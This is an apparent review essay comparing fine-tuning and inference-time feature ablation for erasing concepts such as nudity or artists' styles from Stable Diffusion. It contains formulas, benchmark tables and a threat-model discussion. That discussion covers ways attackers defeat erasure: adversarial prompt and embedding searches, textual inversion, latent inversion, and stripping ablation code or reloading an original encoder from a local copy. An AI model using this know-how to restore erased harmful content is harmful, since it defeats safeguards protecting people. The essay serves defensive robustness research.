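# Is inference-time feature ablation more robust than fine-tuning for removing dangerous concepts?

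## What is being compared, and what counts as an attack

Concept erasure means changing a trained generative model, or the way it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept but its other output stays the same. The concept may be an artist's style, a person's face, nudity or, in a language model, hazardous technical knowledge. Most of the research is on text-to-image models, especially Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download.

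Developers erase concepts after training because filtering the training data and training again takes a lot of compute and can still miss harmful content. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, put the compute needed to train the most powerful diffusion models of the time at 150 to 1,000 GPU days, and Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, call retraining on curated data "costly and impractical". Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, note that offensive images remain in a common training set even after standard filtering. To erase a concept, developers either change the model's weights, usually by fine-tuning, or use feature ablation, which leaves the weights alone and suppresses internal features every time the model runs.

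A model that stops painting like Van Gogh when someone types "Van Gogh" may have lost the ability, or only the link between the name and the ability. Pham and colleagues suspected that many erasure methods amount to input filtering, and concluded that they give "a false sense of security". *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes avoidance, where the edit steers generation away from a concept the model could still draw, from removal, where the model becomes unlikely to draw it under any guidance. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) still describes erased models as easy to break with optimised prompts, even when they behave well on ordinary ones.

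### From noise and a prompt to an image

Stable Diffusion has three main parts. An autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, called embeddings, roughly one per word or word fragment. A denoising network, guided by the embeddings, removes noise from a latent step by step.

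To train that network, developers add random noise to the latent of a captioned image and adjust the network until it can predict the added noise from the noisy latent, the caption and the step number. The training loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure random noise. In each of about 50 rounds, the network estimates the noise that remains, and the sampler subtracts a small part of that estimate. The decoder then turns the result into a picture. The picture depends on the starting noise as well as the prompt, so a person who can choose the noise can partly control the picture without using the prompt.

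The prompt enters through layers called cross-attention, which *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) locates at four resolutions of the network, from 64 down to 8. In each such layer, as Rombach and colleagues define it, the network computes a query Q for every position in the image, and a key K and a value V for every prompt embedding:

Q = W_Q · (image features), K = W_K · (prompt embeddings), V = W_V · (prompt embeddings)

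output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns the match between a position's query and each key into weights that sum to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the values. For example, a patch of sky whose query matches the key for "starry" receives mostly the value for "starry".

The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V are weights, which are learned in training, stored in a file, and the same for every prompt. Q, K, V and everything computed from them are activations, which the network recomputes at every denoising step for every image and then discards. Each block that Cywiński and Deja intervene on produces 1,280 activations at every position of a 16 × 16 grid, at every denoising step.

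One more mechanism sits outside the network. In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced, the sampler asks for two noise estimates at each step, one with the prompt c and one with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = ε(z, ∅) + s · ( ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅) )

Here z is the current latent and s is the guidance scale. With s = 1, the formula returns the ordinary estimate for the prompt. With s = 9, the setting Cywiński and Deja use, an element that is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it becomes 0.2 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.1. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) times the prompted estimate minus w times the unprompted one, so s = 1 + w.) A single network produces both estimates, because its developers randomly blank out captions during training.

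### Three places to intervene

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin et al., 2025) sorts erasure methods by whether they steer the noise predictions, fine-tune the model, manipulate attention feature maps, or adjust the parameters most relevant to the concept. Fine-tuning and parameter adjustment both change weights, so these four types of method intervene in three places.

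Weight-based erasure changes a model's weights, such as W_K and W_V, by further training or by solving an equation for the new values. The developer can then delete the original file and distribute the edited one. Feature ablation leaves the weights unchanged and edits activations while the model runs. In SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja), a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of features. SAeUron multiplies the features tied to the unwanted concept by a negative number and passes the altered activation to the next block.

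Inference-time guidance changes the noise estimate used in sampling, without editing weights or activations. A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in the formula above with the unwanted concept, so the sampler moves away from that concept. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) proposes computing a third noise estimate for a written list of unsafe subjects and subtracting a scaled version of it wherever the prompt's own estimate leans toward those subjects.

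Guidance and ablation both act at run time and leave the weights unchanged, and *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) groups them together as "model steering". This grouping is misleading for robustness because the two methods have different weaknesses. Under guidance, the network computes its full estimate for the prompt, including the forbidden content, before the correction is subtracted, so an attacker needs only a prompt whose estimate the subtraction fails to cancel. Ablation suppresses features halfway through the computation, so the attacker must get the concept past that point by some other route. Attack results differ accordingly within the paper's steering group, where the success rate of the same attack ranges from 20% against SAeUron to 65% against a mild setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. An attack that defeats a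 negative prompt is therefore not evidence against feature ablation. Defences that edit the prompt's embedding before it reaches the denoising network also do not count as feature ablation here.

### What the attacker may touch

An attack is an attempt to make the defended model produce the erased concept. The attacker's access determines what a success or failure proves.

The most limited attacker has black-box access and can only submit prompts and look at the images, like any customer of a commercial website. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines white-box access as having the model's architecture and parameters and being able to observe its internal states and compute gradients. A gradient gives the direction to change each number in the input to bring a chosen output closer, so the attacker can search systematically instead of guessing. The search can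 cover real words or embeddings that correspond to no word. Textual inversion, for example, learns such an embedding from example images while the model stays frozen. A service that accepts only typed text would never receive that embedding, so when textual inversion succeeds, it shows that the concept is still reachable inside the model, but not that an ordinary user could reach it.

Other attacks bypass the text prompt. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) covers three input routes: prompts, learned embeddings, and inverted latents (starting noise computed backwards from a real picture). *TINA* (2026) uses inversion with an empty prompt, arguing that text-only tests treat a concept as erased once its link to words is cut, even though the visual knowledge persists. Lu and colleagues give the defended model a picture with a masked region, or an image that the undefended model has generated for only 5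 or 10 of 50 steps. They also try adding extra noise during sampling. These tests probe parts of the model that prompts do not reach, but some also supply part of the answer, such as three quarters of a Van Gogh for the model to complete.

The most powerful attacker can change the model itself. Pham and colleagues rule this out because fine-tuning on enough example images would trivially restore a concept. Their attacker can read the weights, knows the erasure method, and has example images and moderate computing power, but can't change the weights. Mansi and colleagues make the same distinction and separately test whether changing the model restores the concept. The two kinds of erasure differ most against an attacker who can change the model. Feature ablation is extra code that runs alongside an intact model, so anyone who runs their own copy can leave the code out. Undoing a weight edit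 takes at least some retraining, unless the original file is still in circulation. This difference disappears when the model runs on a company's server, where users can't remove the code or retrain the model.

### Adaptive and transferred attacks

How much access an attacker has is separate from whether the attack takes the defence into account. For example, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which studies a different kind of system, gives its adaptive attacker the defence's mechanism and decision rules, but no weights or gradients and only ten rounds of queries.

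*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the standard definition of an adaptive attack. The attacker builds it after the defence is completely specified, uses knowledge of that defence, and is limited only by the stated threat model. A transferred attack is built against another model, often the undefended original, and reused unchanged. Mansi and colleagues call an adversary who uses one "static".

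Transferred attacks make a defence look stronger than it is. The attacker has tuned the prompt to the quirks of one model, and almost any change to that model can stop it working. A failure shows only that this particular prompt no longer works, and a fresh search on the defended model might find another within minutes. The bias becomes serious when comparing defences. Suppose a tester runs a gradient search directly on a fine-tuned model, but tests feature ablation with prompts optimised on the model without it. Ablation will tend to look more robust even if the two defences are equally weak.

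Running the search on the defended model is necessary but may not be enough. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around seven of nine recently accepted defences for image classifiers. Several had looked strong because they disrupted the gradient, which stalled standard searches even though inputs that fooled the classifier existed. One defence switched off neurons at random, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws and fixed a numerical fault, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero at the larger of two perturbation sizes.

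Erasure methods with hard thresholds raise the same suspicion. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) describes an inference-time defence that switches on when a similarity score passes a cutoff. It reports that a standard white-box attack succeeded 0.0% of the time, and it credits the on/off gate. That may be right, but the gate is flat on either side of the cutoff, which gives a gradient search no direction. The attack could therefore also have failed because its search missed inputs that work. Only an attack designed for the gate could distinguish these explanations. SAeUron also has a threshold, below which it leaves a feature unchanged.

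A defence can fail even if its designers attempted adaptive tests of their own. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 such defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Five years later, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 language-model defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

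### Measuring erasure

Unlearning accuracy is the share of images, requested with the erased concept, in which a classifier does not find it. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that do produce the concept, according to some detector. For a set A of attack prompts it is

ASR = (1 / |A|) · Σ D(image from prompt)

where D equals 1 if the detector finds the concept and 0 otherwise. High unlearning accuracy and low attack success are good for the defender. Retention is how well the model still produces everything else.

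Most groups detect nudity with a program called NudeNet, but they configure it differently. Schramowski and colleagues count only exposed genitalia, while Mansi and colleagues count nearly every exposed body part except faces, feet and bellies. The same image can count as a success in one paper and a failure in the other, so figures from different papers should not be ranked together.

*UnlearnCanvas* (2024), the main benchmark for styles and objects, avoids part of this problem by using a more accurate classifier. Zhang, Fan and colleagues built it by rendering 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object in 60 artistic styles. They evaluate on 50 styles and hold back the other ten. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on these images and trained classifiers for style and object. The style classifier labels 98.8% of the tuned model's images correctly, compared with 41.2% in the same test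 with a collection of real paintings. This accuracy depends on "styles" that are uniform digital filters, and nothing in the set is dangerous.

Every image has both a style and an object, so the benchmark gives two retention scores. If the erased concept is a style, in-domain retention is the classifier's accuracy on the other styles, and cross-domain retention is its accuracy on objects. Cross-domain retention can reveal damage that unlearning accuracy does not measure. ESD, a fine-tuning method, and UCE, a direct edit of the weights, both reach about 98% unlearning accuracy on styles, but cross-domain retention is 94% for ESD and 48% for UCE.

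Defences against unsafe content are usually tested with I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts". Schramowski and colleagues collected its 4,703 prompts from real users of Stable Diffusion, in seven categories from hate to illegal activity. Only 1.5% of the prompts are toxic in their wording, yet classifiers flagged 39% of the images that the undefended model produced from them. I2P is therefore a good test of whether a model produces unsafe images by accident. Later papers often list it among attacks, but it is one only in a weak sense, because nobody wrote the prompts to defeat a defence. Mansi and colleagues find nudity in only 17.9% of the images that undefended Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes from I2P, so a defended score of 2% is a drop of about 16 percentage points.

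Robustness figures mean little unless retention is reported with them. A model that returns a grey square for every prompt has perfect unlearning accuracy and an attack success rate of zero. Real methods can gain some of their robustness in the same way, and figures from Lu and colleagues show how much this can matter. The methods they tested include STEREO, which combines a search for adversarial prompts with fine-tuning, and RECE, which repeatedly edits the weights using a formula. The last row below is a calculation of what RECE would score if 26% of its images, chosen at random, were replaced with blanks.

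| Method | Accuracy on unrelated concepts | Success of an optimised prompt attack |
|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 52.8% | 3.7% |
| RECE | 71.7% | 7.2% |
| RECE with 26% of images blanked | 52.8% | 5.3% |

Judged by attack success alone, STEREO looks about twice as robust as RECE. More than half of that gap closes if RECE's images are blanked at random until its retention matches STEREO's, although random blanking is not a real defense, because an attacker can repeat the request. Under textual inversion, the same adjustment lowers attack success against RECE from 58% to 43%, still far above STEREO's 6%. Damage to the rest of the model therefore does not explain STEREO's advantage against textual inversion.

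## How erasure by changing weights works

Methods that erase a concept by changing weights differ in what they train the model to produce when someone asks for that concept. Some push the output away from the concept without specifying a replacement, and others train the model to produce a specific substitute. This choice affects how much of the concept survives and how much the model's other abilities degrade.

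### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs the name of the concept but no images of it. ESD uses two copies of the denoising network, one frozen and one in training. At each step, the copy in training produces a partly denoised latent z from the concept's name c. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in z twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt, and ESD combines the two estimates into a target:

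target = ε*(z, ∅) − η · ( ε*(z, c) − ε*(z, ∅) )

Here ε* is the frozen copy's estimate and η is the strength of the erasure. Training reduces the squared difference between this target and the other copy's estimate for c. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this training step 1,000 times.

The formula is classifier-free guidance with a minus sign. Suppose one element of the estimate is 0.2 with the empty prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh", so the name adds 0.3. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the network is trained to output −0.1 for "Van Gogh" instead of 0.5. Guidance then magnifies the difference during sampling. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided estimate is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. The edited model's is 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, if its estimate for the empty prompt hasn't changed.

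Gandikota and colleagues derive the target from a rule about probabilities:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

The more strongly the original model associates an image x with the concept, the rarer that image should become. The left side of the rule contains no prompt, so taken literally it would make Van Gogh's style rarer for every prompt. But the training loss only compares estimates made with c as the prompt, so other ways of producing the style are affected only if they depend on the same weights.

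ESD has two versions, which train different weights. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network. It removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him and has little effect on other styles. ESD-u trains the rest of the denoising network, including layers that help draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". Its effect is wider, so erasing Van Gogh this way also removes parts of his style from images in other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears in images whose prompts never mention it. ESD-u reduced the number of images showing exposed body parts on the I2P prompts from 796 to 134.

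The loss function has no term that protects other concepts, a limitation that *CRCE* (2025) highlights. Stronger erasure damages those concepts more. Raising η from 1 to 10 made ESD-u remove 92% of nudity rather than 83%, but the drop in accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%. The method also worked less well on broad concepts. After Gandikota and colleagues erased "church", a classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the images, because the model had mostly learned to leave out the crosses.

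Gandikota and colleagues claim in their abstract that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but the evidence in the paper is much weaker than that. Their closest thing to a robustness test is an experiment with the Eiffel Tower. They erased five paraphrases, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and then prompted for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. They conclude that ESD responds to meaning and doesn't overfit to specific words. That seems fair, but about half of the towers still appeared after a change of wording that nobody had optimised to get around the erasure.

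### Unified Concept Editing

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) skips training and calculates new weights directly, in under a minute. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, apply it to W_K and W_V, the cross-attention matrices that turn prompt embeddings into keys and values. The developer supplies a set E of concepts to erase and a set P of concepts to preserve. For each erased embedding c_i, the developer also picks a replacement c_i*, such as "art" for an artist's name or the empty prompt for nudity. The new matrix W should then minimise

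Σ_{i in E} ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ_{j in P} ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum makes each erased name produce the key or value of its replacement. The second holds the preserved names where they were. Because the whole expression is quadratic in W, it has an exact minimum:

W = ( Σ_E W_old c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ ) · ( Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ )⁻¹

In a toy version of the edit, each embedding has two numbers and W_old is the single row (4, 1). "Van Gogh" is (1, 0), with value 4, and a preserved concept is (0, 1), with value 1. If the replacement for Van Gogh also has value 1, the solution is W = (1, 1). Van Gogh's value drops from 4 to 1, and the preserved concept's value stays at 1. A neighbouring artist at (0.8, 0.6), listed for neither erasure nor preservation, drops from 3.8 to 1.4. In this example, an embedding's value changes in proportion to its overlap with the erased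 embedding. UCE can therefore damage close neighbours, and it can miss embeddings that produce the erased concept but point in a different direction. UCE also leaves every layer outside cross-attention unchanged.

The method scales to many concepts, up to a point. Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists from one model with little loss of image quality, but at 500 artists the standard measure of image fidelity became about five times worse. UCE reduced nudity by 49%, about as much as ESD-x but less than ESD-u, which reduced it by 64%. The ESD paper reported an 83% reduction for ESD-u with the same prompts and detector.

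### Lowering the likelihood, or replacing the concept

Gradient ascent, a more obvious approach than either, reverses training by increasing the error in the model's predicted noise on images of the unwanted concept. It uses those images and their captions but doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used it to make a small diffusion model forget airplanes, but its images of cars, birds and horses also got worse. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) tried a version that capped the error and penalized changes to the weights, but it still harmed closely related concepts.

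Kumari and colleagues do better by giving the model a destination, which they call an anchor concept. To erase Grumpy Cat, an internet-famous animal, they generate 1,000 images from 200 prompts about cats, then replace "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. Fine-tuning makes the noise estimate for the altered prompt match the estimate for the original one, given the same noisy image:

loss = ‖ ε(z, "photo of a cat") − ε(z, "photo of a Grumpy Cat") ‖

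The first estimate serves as a fixed target. A second term trains the model on ordinary cat images with ordinary captions, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the edit could otherwise damage the model's other cats too. Training covers 200 phrasings, compared with ESD's single name, but all 200 contain the name "Grumpy Cat". When Kumari and colleagues changed only the embedding of the name, a slight misspelling brought Grumpy Cat back. The erasure was robust to misspellings when they changed the cross-attention weights instead.

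Selective Amnesia, by Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, also trains the model on substitute images, and it adds explicit protection for everything else. Heng and Soh first tried to lower the concept's likelihood directly, on a small model of handwritten digits. The model kept drawing the zeros it was supposed to forget, and its other digits got worse. One reason is that such models give only a lower bound on the likelihood of an image, and pushing down a lower bound need not push down the likelihood itself. Raising the likelihood of something else in the concept's place avoids the problem. The full objective, which training maximises, is

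log p(surrogate images | c_f) − λ Σ_i (F_i / 2)(θ_i − θ_i*)² + log p(replayed images | c_r)

The first term trains the model to produce surrogate images, such as noise or pictures of a more acceptable subject, when prompted with the forgotten concept c_f. The middle term penalises each weight θ_i for moving from its old value θ_i*, in proportion to an importance score F_i, which measures how strongly the model's output depends on that weight. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5λ to the loss if its importance is 100, but 0.005λ if its importance is 1. This penalty keeps the rest of the model working, though it may also limit changes to weights that the forgotten concept shares with other concepts. The last term trains the model on other concepts c_r, using images it generated before the edit.

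SalUn, a method by Fan and colleagues, uses gradients to find the weights that matter most for the concept and changes only those. It trains the model to draw a different concept when a prompt names the original one. The other weights stay the same, including any that could help the model draw the original concept from a different input.

*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains on the network's attention rather than its output. The method gives the network noisy images of, say, Elon Musk along with his name. It adds up the squares of the attention weights from positions in the image to the name, and changes the network to shrink that sum. About 35 steps, or 30 seconds, can be enough. The loss reaches zero once those weights are zero, even if the network can still draw the face. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and define forgetting as separating "concept prompts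 and visual contents".

### Training signals that depend on the prompt

All of these methods except plain gradient ascent were designed around the model's response to a name or a list of prompts, and even gradient ascent normally uses captioned images. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) further tested Pham and colleagues' suspicion that erasure works as input filtering. The researchers searched for embeddings that make an ESD model paint like Van Gogh, at set distances from the embedding of his name. The search failed close to the name, but over most of the remaining input space it worked about as well as on the original model.

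Their alternative, a task vector, has no prompt in its training signal. The developer first fine-tunes the model to produce the unwanted concept, without any prompt, and records how far every weight moved. Subtracting that movement from the original weights should then make the model worse at the concept:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

θ_edited = θ_original − α · τ

If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, then τ is 0.06 for that weight, and with α = 1 the edited weight is 0.44.

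Pham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a task vector on a toy model that draws digits from "prompts" of eight numbers, which is small enough to search thoroughly. Three allowed values per number give 3⁸ = 6,561 prompts, and finer grids give more. They erased the digit 0 once by fine-tuning on the prompt for 0 and once with a task vector, then found the prompt in each grid that was best at bringing the zeros back. The fine-tuned model still drew zeros with high probability for some other prompt. The task vector lowered that probability at every grid size, which supports the idea that removing the prompt from the training signal helps, at least in a tiny model.

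In a large model, α is hard to choose. Subtraction affects everything that shares weights with the concept, so an α large enough to erase the concept can damage other things the model has learned. Pham and colleagues find a varied set of embeddings that all produce the concept, then set α by testing how strong the edit must be to stop them. α therefore depends on a sample of inputs, although the direction of the edit does not.

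### Scores on ordinary prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested most of these methods on UnlearnCanvas in February 2024, using ordinary prompts that named the erased style or object. In the table, "erased" is unlearning accuracy and "kept" is in-domain retention.

| Method | Styles erased | Styles kept | Objects erased | Objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.58% | 80.97% | 92.15% | 55.78% |
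| UCE | 98.40% | 60.22% | 94.31% | 39.35% |
| SalUn | 86.26% | 90.39% | 86.91% | 96.35% |
| Ablating Concepts | 60.82% | 96.01% | 46.67% | 90.11% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.48% | 56.77% | 45.64% | 90.63% |

UCE erases objects most effectively but also does the most damage. SalUn erases about seven points less and keeps nearly all of the other objects. The images each method draws in place of the erased object may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that ESD mostly replaced erased objects with shapeless textures, which the classifier labelled "Sea" or "Trees". SalUn's replacements fell into 11 different classes, and the images kept recognisable outlines and more of the requested style.

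The ranking of ESD and UCE does not carry over to other tests. In UCE's own paper, erasing one of ten everyday objects with UCE left accuracy on the other nine at 79.8%, compared with 63.2% for ESD-u. Results for Ablating Concepts vary even more. When Pham and colleagues asked for erased objects by name in 2023, a classifier recognised them in only 0.04% of the method's images, compared with more than half on UnlearnCanvas. The base models and settings differ, so a score on one test is a poor predictor of the score on another. In the same 2023 comparison, weight changes blocked ordinary requests for erased objects better than inference-time guidance did. The classifier recognised the objects in 0.04% to 10.6% of images from the five weight-based methods, compared with 23.0% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 28.6% for negative prompts.

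Weight edits are imprecise when the target is narrow. Zhang and colleagues tried to erase only specific combinations, such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh, while keeping dogs in other styles and other subjects in Van Gogh's style. ESD removed 91% of the combinations, but accuracy fell to 5% on other objects in the same style and to 15% on the same object in other styles. They attribute this to ESD's reliance on a single prompt, which poorly defines where the erasure should stop. SalUn did less damage to related concepts but removed only 42% of the combinations.

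When Zhang and colleagues erased six styles one after another, later edits partly restored styles that earlier edits had removed. They took this as a sign that the weights still contained knowledge of the erased styles. UCE's average retention also fell from 81% to 29% at the second request.

### What newer methods change

Several methods from 2026 try to broaden the training signal or limit the damage. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) replaces the single keyword with a distribution of prompts that express the concept in different ways. It reports better erasure and retention than keyword-based training, and stronger resistance to attacks that try to recover the concept. Training on varied prompts addresses the weakness that the Van Gogh search exposed, but only for inputs that resemble those prompts. RECE and STEREO go further and target adversarial prompts.

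Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, aim to preserve neighbouring concepts, such as Will Smith when the target is Barack Obama. They argue that ESD, UCE and Ablating Concepts cause damage because the target can be far from the concept that replaces it, which requires large weight changes. Their method changes the same key and value matrices but stops early. A "push" loss falls to zero once the new key or value for "Barack Obama" is sufficiently unlike the old one. A "pull" loss applies only if the name loses too much of its original similarity to a generic concept such as "person", with the limit set at 40%. The method balances erasure and retention better than earlier methods for celebrities, artistic styles and branded characters. Chatthee and colleagues did not design it to resist attacks, and stopping early may leave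 more of the concept for an attacker to find.

Other work adapts the older designs to new models. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. It also notes that MACE, a successor that trains a small add-on for each of up to 100 concepts, does not suit models that generate images piece by piece. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats a UCE-style calculation to obtain a matrix with many zero entries. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) applies erasure to flow-matching models, which are newer than diffusion models but related to them, and treats erasure as a reward to maximise.

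In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) edit the text encoder and leave the denoising network unchanged. Earlier research had traced visual attributes to the encoder's first block, but edits aimed at that block's output were crude. One such edit cut nudity on a set of I2P prompts from 24.8% to 0.75%, but it also lowered the score for how well ordinary images match their prompts from 0.310 to 0.187. Lee and colleagues still change only the first block's weights, but they compute the loss at the last block, where the encoder has combined the words into an overall meaning. Training moves the concept's final embeddings toward random vectors or toward those of a broader category such as "painting".

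Flux, a newer image model, uses the same text encoder, so the edited encoder also works there without further training. But the denoising network can still generate whatever it could before. Anyone who runs their own copy of the model can undo the erasure by loading the original encoder, which is public, so this weight edit is about as easy to remove as feature ablation.

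## How erasure by ablating internal features works

To ablate a concept, the developer first has to find it in the model's activations. Switching off a single neuron rarely works, because each neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Most methods therefore start by training a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of features that are easier to match to concepts than individual neurons are.

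### The sparse autoencoder

Take the activation at one position in the image, a vector x. The encoder converts x into a longer list z with one entry per feature, and the decoder adds the features back together to approximate x:

z = TopK( W_enc · (x − b) )

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

Here b is a learned offset and each column of W_dec is one feature. Each entry of z is a feature's activity, the amount of that feature in the sum. The TopK step keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. In SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja's method, x has 1,280 numbers, the dictionary has 20,480 features, and k is 32.

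Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · L_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by a small α, brings long-inactive features back into use. Neither term refers to concepts. Because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, it often gives a recurring pattern, such as a rabbit's face and ears, its own feature. But the loss is just as low if two concepts share a feature, or if one concept is split across five, provided the reconstruction is equally good.

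Cywiński and Deja trained one autoencoder for objects and one for styles. They generated images from 81,600 short prompts covering the 20 objects and 50 styles of UnlearnCanvas, and recorded activations at each of 50 denoising steps. During training, each patch uses k = 32 features on average across a batch, so a detailed patch can use more and a plain background fewer. Training took 28 hours for objects and 59 hours for styles on one graphics card. After that, erasing any of the 70 concepts only requires choosing which features to ablate and how strongly.

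### From features to erasure

Cywiński and Deja chose where to attach the autoencoders by disabling the denoising network's cross-attention blocks one at a time and checking how the images changed. Disabling one block in the second half of the network removed almost all of an image's style, so they attached the style autoencoder there. Disabling the preceding block damaged objects the most, so they attached the object autoencoder there. But the objects were still visible in degraded form, so other parts of the network must help generate them, and SAeUron doesn't edit those parts.

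The next step is to find the features that belong to the concept. SAeUron gives feature i a score:

score(i) = μ_i(concept) / Σ_j μ_j(concept) − μ_i(others) / Σ_j μ_j(others)

μ_i is the feature's average activity, either on images of the concept or on other images. If a feature accounts for 3% of all activity on butterfly images and 0.5% on the rest, its score is 0.025. A feature that is active everywhere scores close to zero. SAeUron repeats the calculation for each denoising step and selects only the features with the very highest scores. For styles, this means one feature out of 20,480 at each step. For objects, it means 1.9 on average.

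While the model generates an image, SAeUron passes each activation through the encoder and changes the selected features according to this rule:

new z_i = γ · μ_i(concept) · z_i, if z_i > μ_i(all images)

new z_i = z_i, otherwise

The multiplier γ is a negative number that sets the strength of the erasure. The decoder then turns the edited list back into an activation for the next block.

In a toy example with invented numbers, a "cat" feature has an activity of 4.0 at one position. Its average activity is 2.0 on cat images and 0.6 on all images, and γ is −1. Since 4.0 is above 0.6, the new activity is −1 × 2.0 × 4.0 = −8, so the decoder subtracts eight units of "cat" instead of adding four. At another position, the feature's activity is 0.5, which is below 0.6, so it stays unchanged.

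SAeUron therefore pushes the feature's activation well below zero, whereas deleting the feature would only set it to zero. Cywiński and Deja use γ = −1 for every style but tune γ separately for each object, with values from −1 to −30. At −30, the cat feature in the toy case would go from 4.0 to −240. Objects plausibly need such a strong edit because the rest of the network keeps generating them, and the edit has to outweigh that.

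### What the rule leaves in place

A concept may be represented in more features than SAeUron selects. Cywiński and Deja tested how accurately a simple classifier could use feature activities alone to identify the object the model was drawing. The selected features gave high accuracy, but the same number of randomly chosen features also did much better than chance. So features that SAeUron doesn't change also contain information about the object, although the model may not be able to use them to draw it.

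Concepts absent from the autoencoder's training data are even harder to erase. When Cywiński and Deja trained an autoencoder on only half of the styles, it erased 99.8% of those but only 51.0% of the others. A developer may therefore have to retrain the autoencoder to erase a new concept.

The threshold leaves weak traces of a concept in place, and the network can still use them to draw it. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, used SAeUron's features and thresholds only to locate an object, then replaced the activations at those positions. This erased the object in 49.1% of images. Replacing the activations at adjacent positions as well erased it in 85.4%. Much of the information the network needed to draw the object was evidently at positions where no selected feature exceeded its threshold.

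The autoencoder fails to reconstruct part of the activation. SAeUron's two autoencoders leave 18% and 20% of the variance in the activations unexplained. After the edit, the developer can either add the reconstruction error, x − x̂, back or leave it out, and published accounts of SAeUron differ on which happens. Cywiński and Deja write that they preserve the error term, but their printed pseudocode can't run as written because it adds a list of 20,480 feature activities to a vector of 1,280 numbers. Cassano and colleagues give an equation for SAeUron in which the decoder's output replaces the activation, with no error term.

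The equations alone don't show whether SAeUron's released code adds the reconstruction error back or drops it, but the choice affects robustness. If the code adds the error back, nearly a fifth of the variance reaches the next block unedited, along with whatever part of the concept it contains. Dropping the error prevents this but removes some detail from every image, including those unrelated to the concept. SAeUron's high retention on styles is weak evidence that it adds the error back.

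### Training features to match concepts

On ordinary prompts, SAeUron erases 96.8% of styles while keeping 98.7% of other styles and 98.1% of objects. ESD erases slightly more styles but keeps far fewer of the others. SAeUron compares less well on objects, where it erases slightly fewer than SalUn and does more damage to everything else.

Two later methods try to improve the results on objects by changing how the autoencoder learns. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, give each concept one designated feature. They begin with an ordinary autoencoder, find the highest-scoring feature for each concept, and continue training with labels taken from the prompts. Whenever concept c is present, training adds the penalty

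−log σ(v_c)

where v_c is the designated feature's activity before the TopK step, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is 0.69 if v_c is 0 and falls to 0.05 if v_c is 3. Another term discourages object features and style features from rising and falling together.

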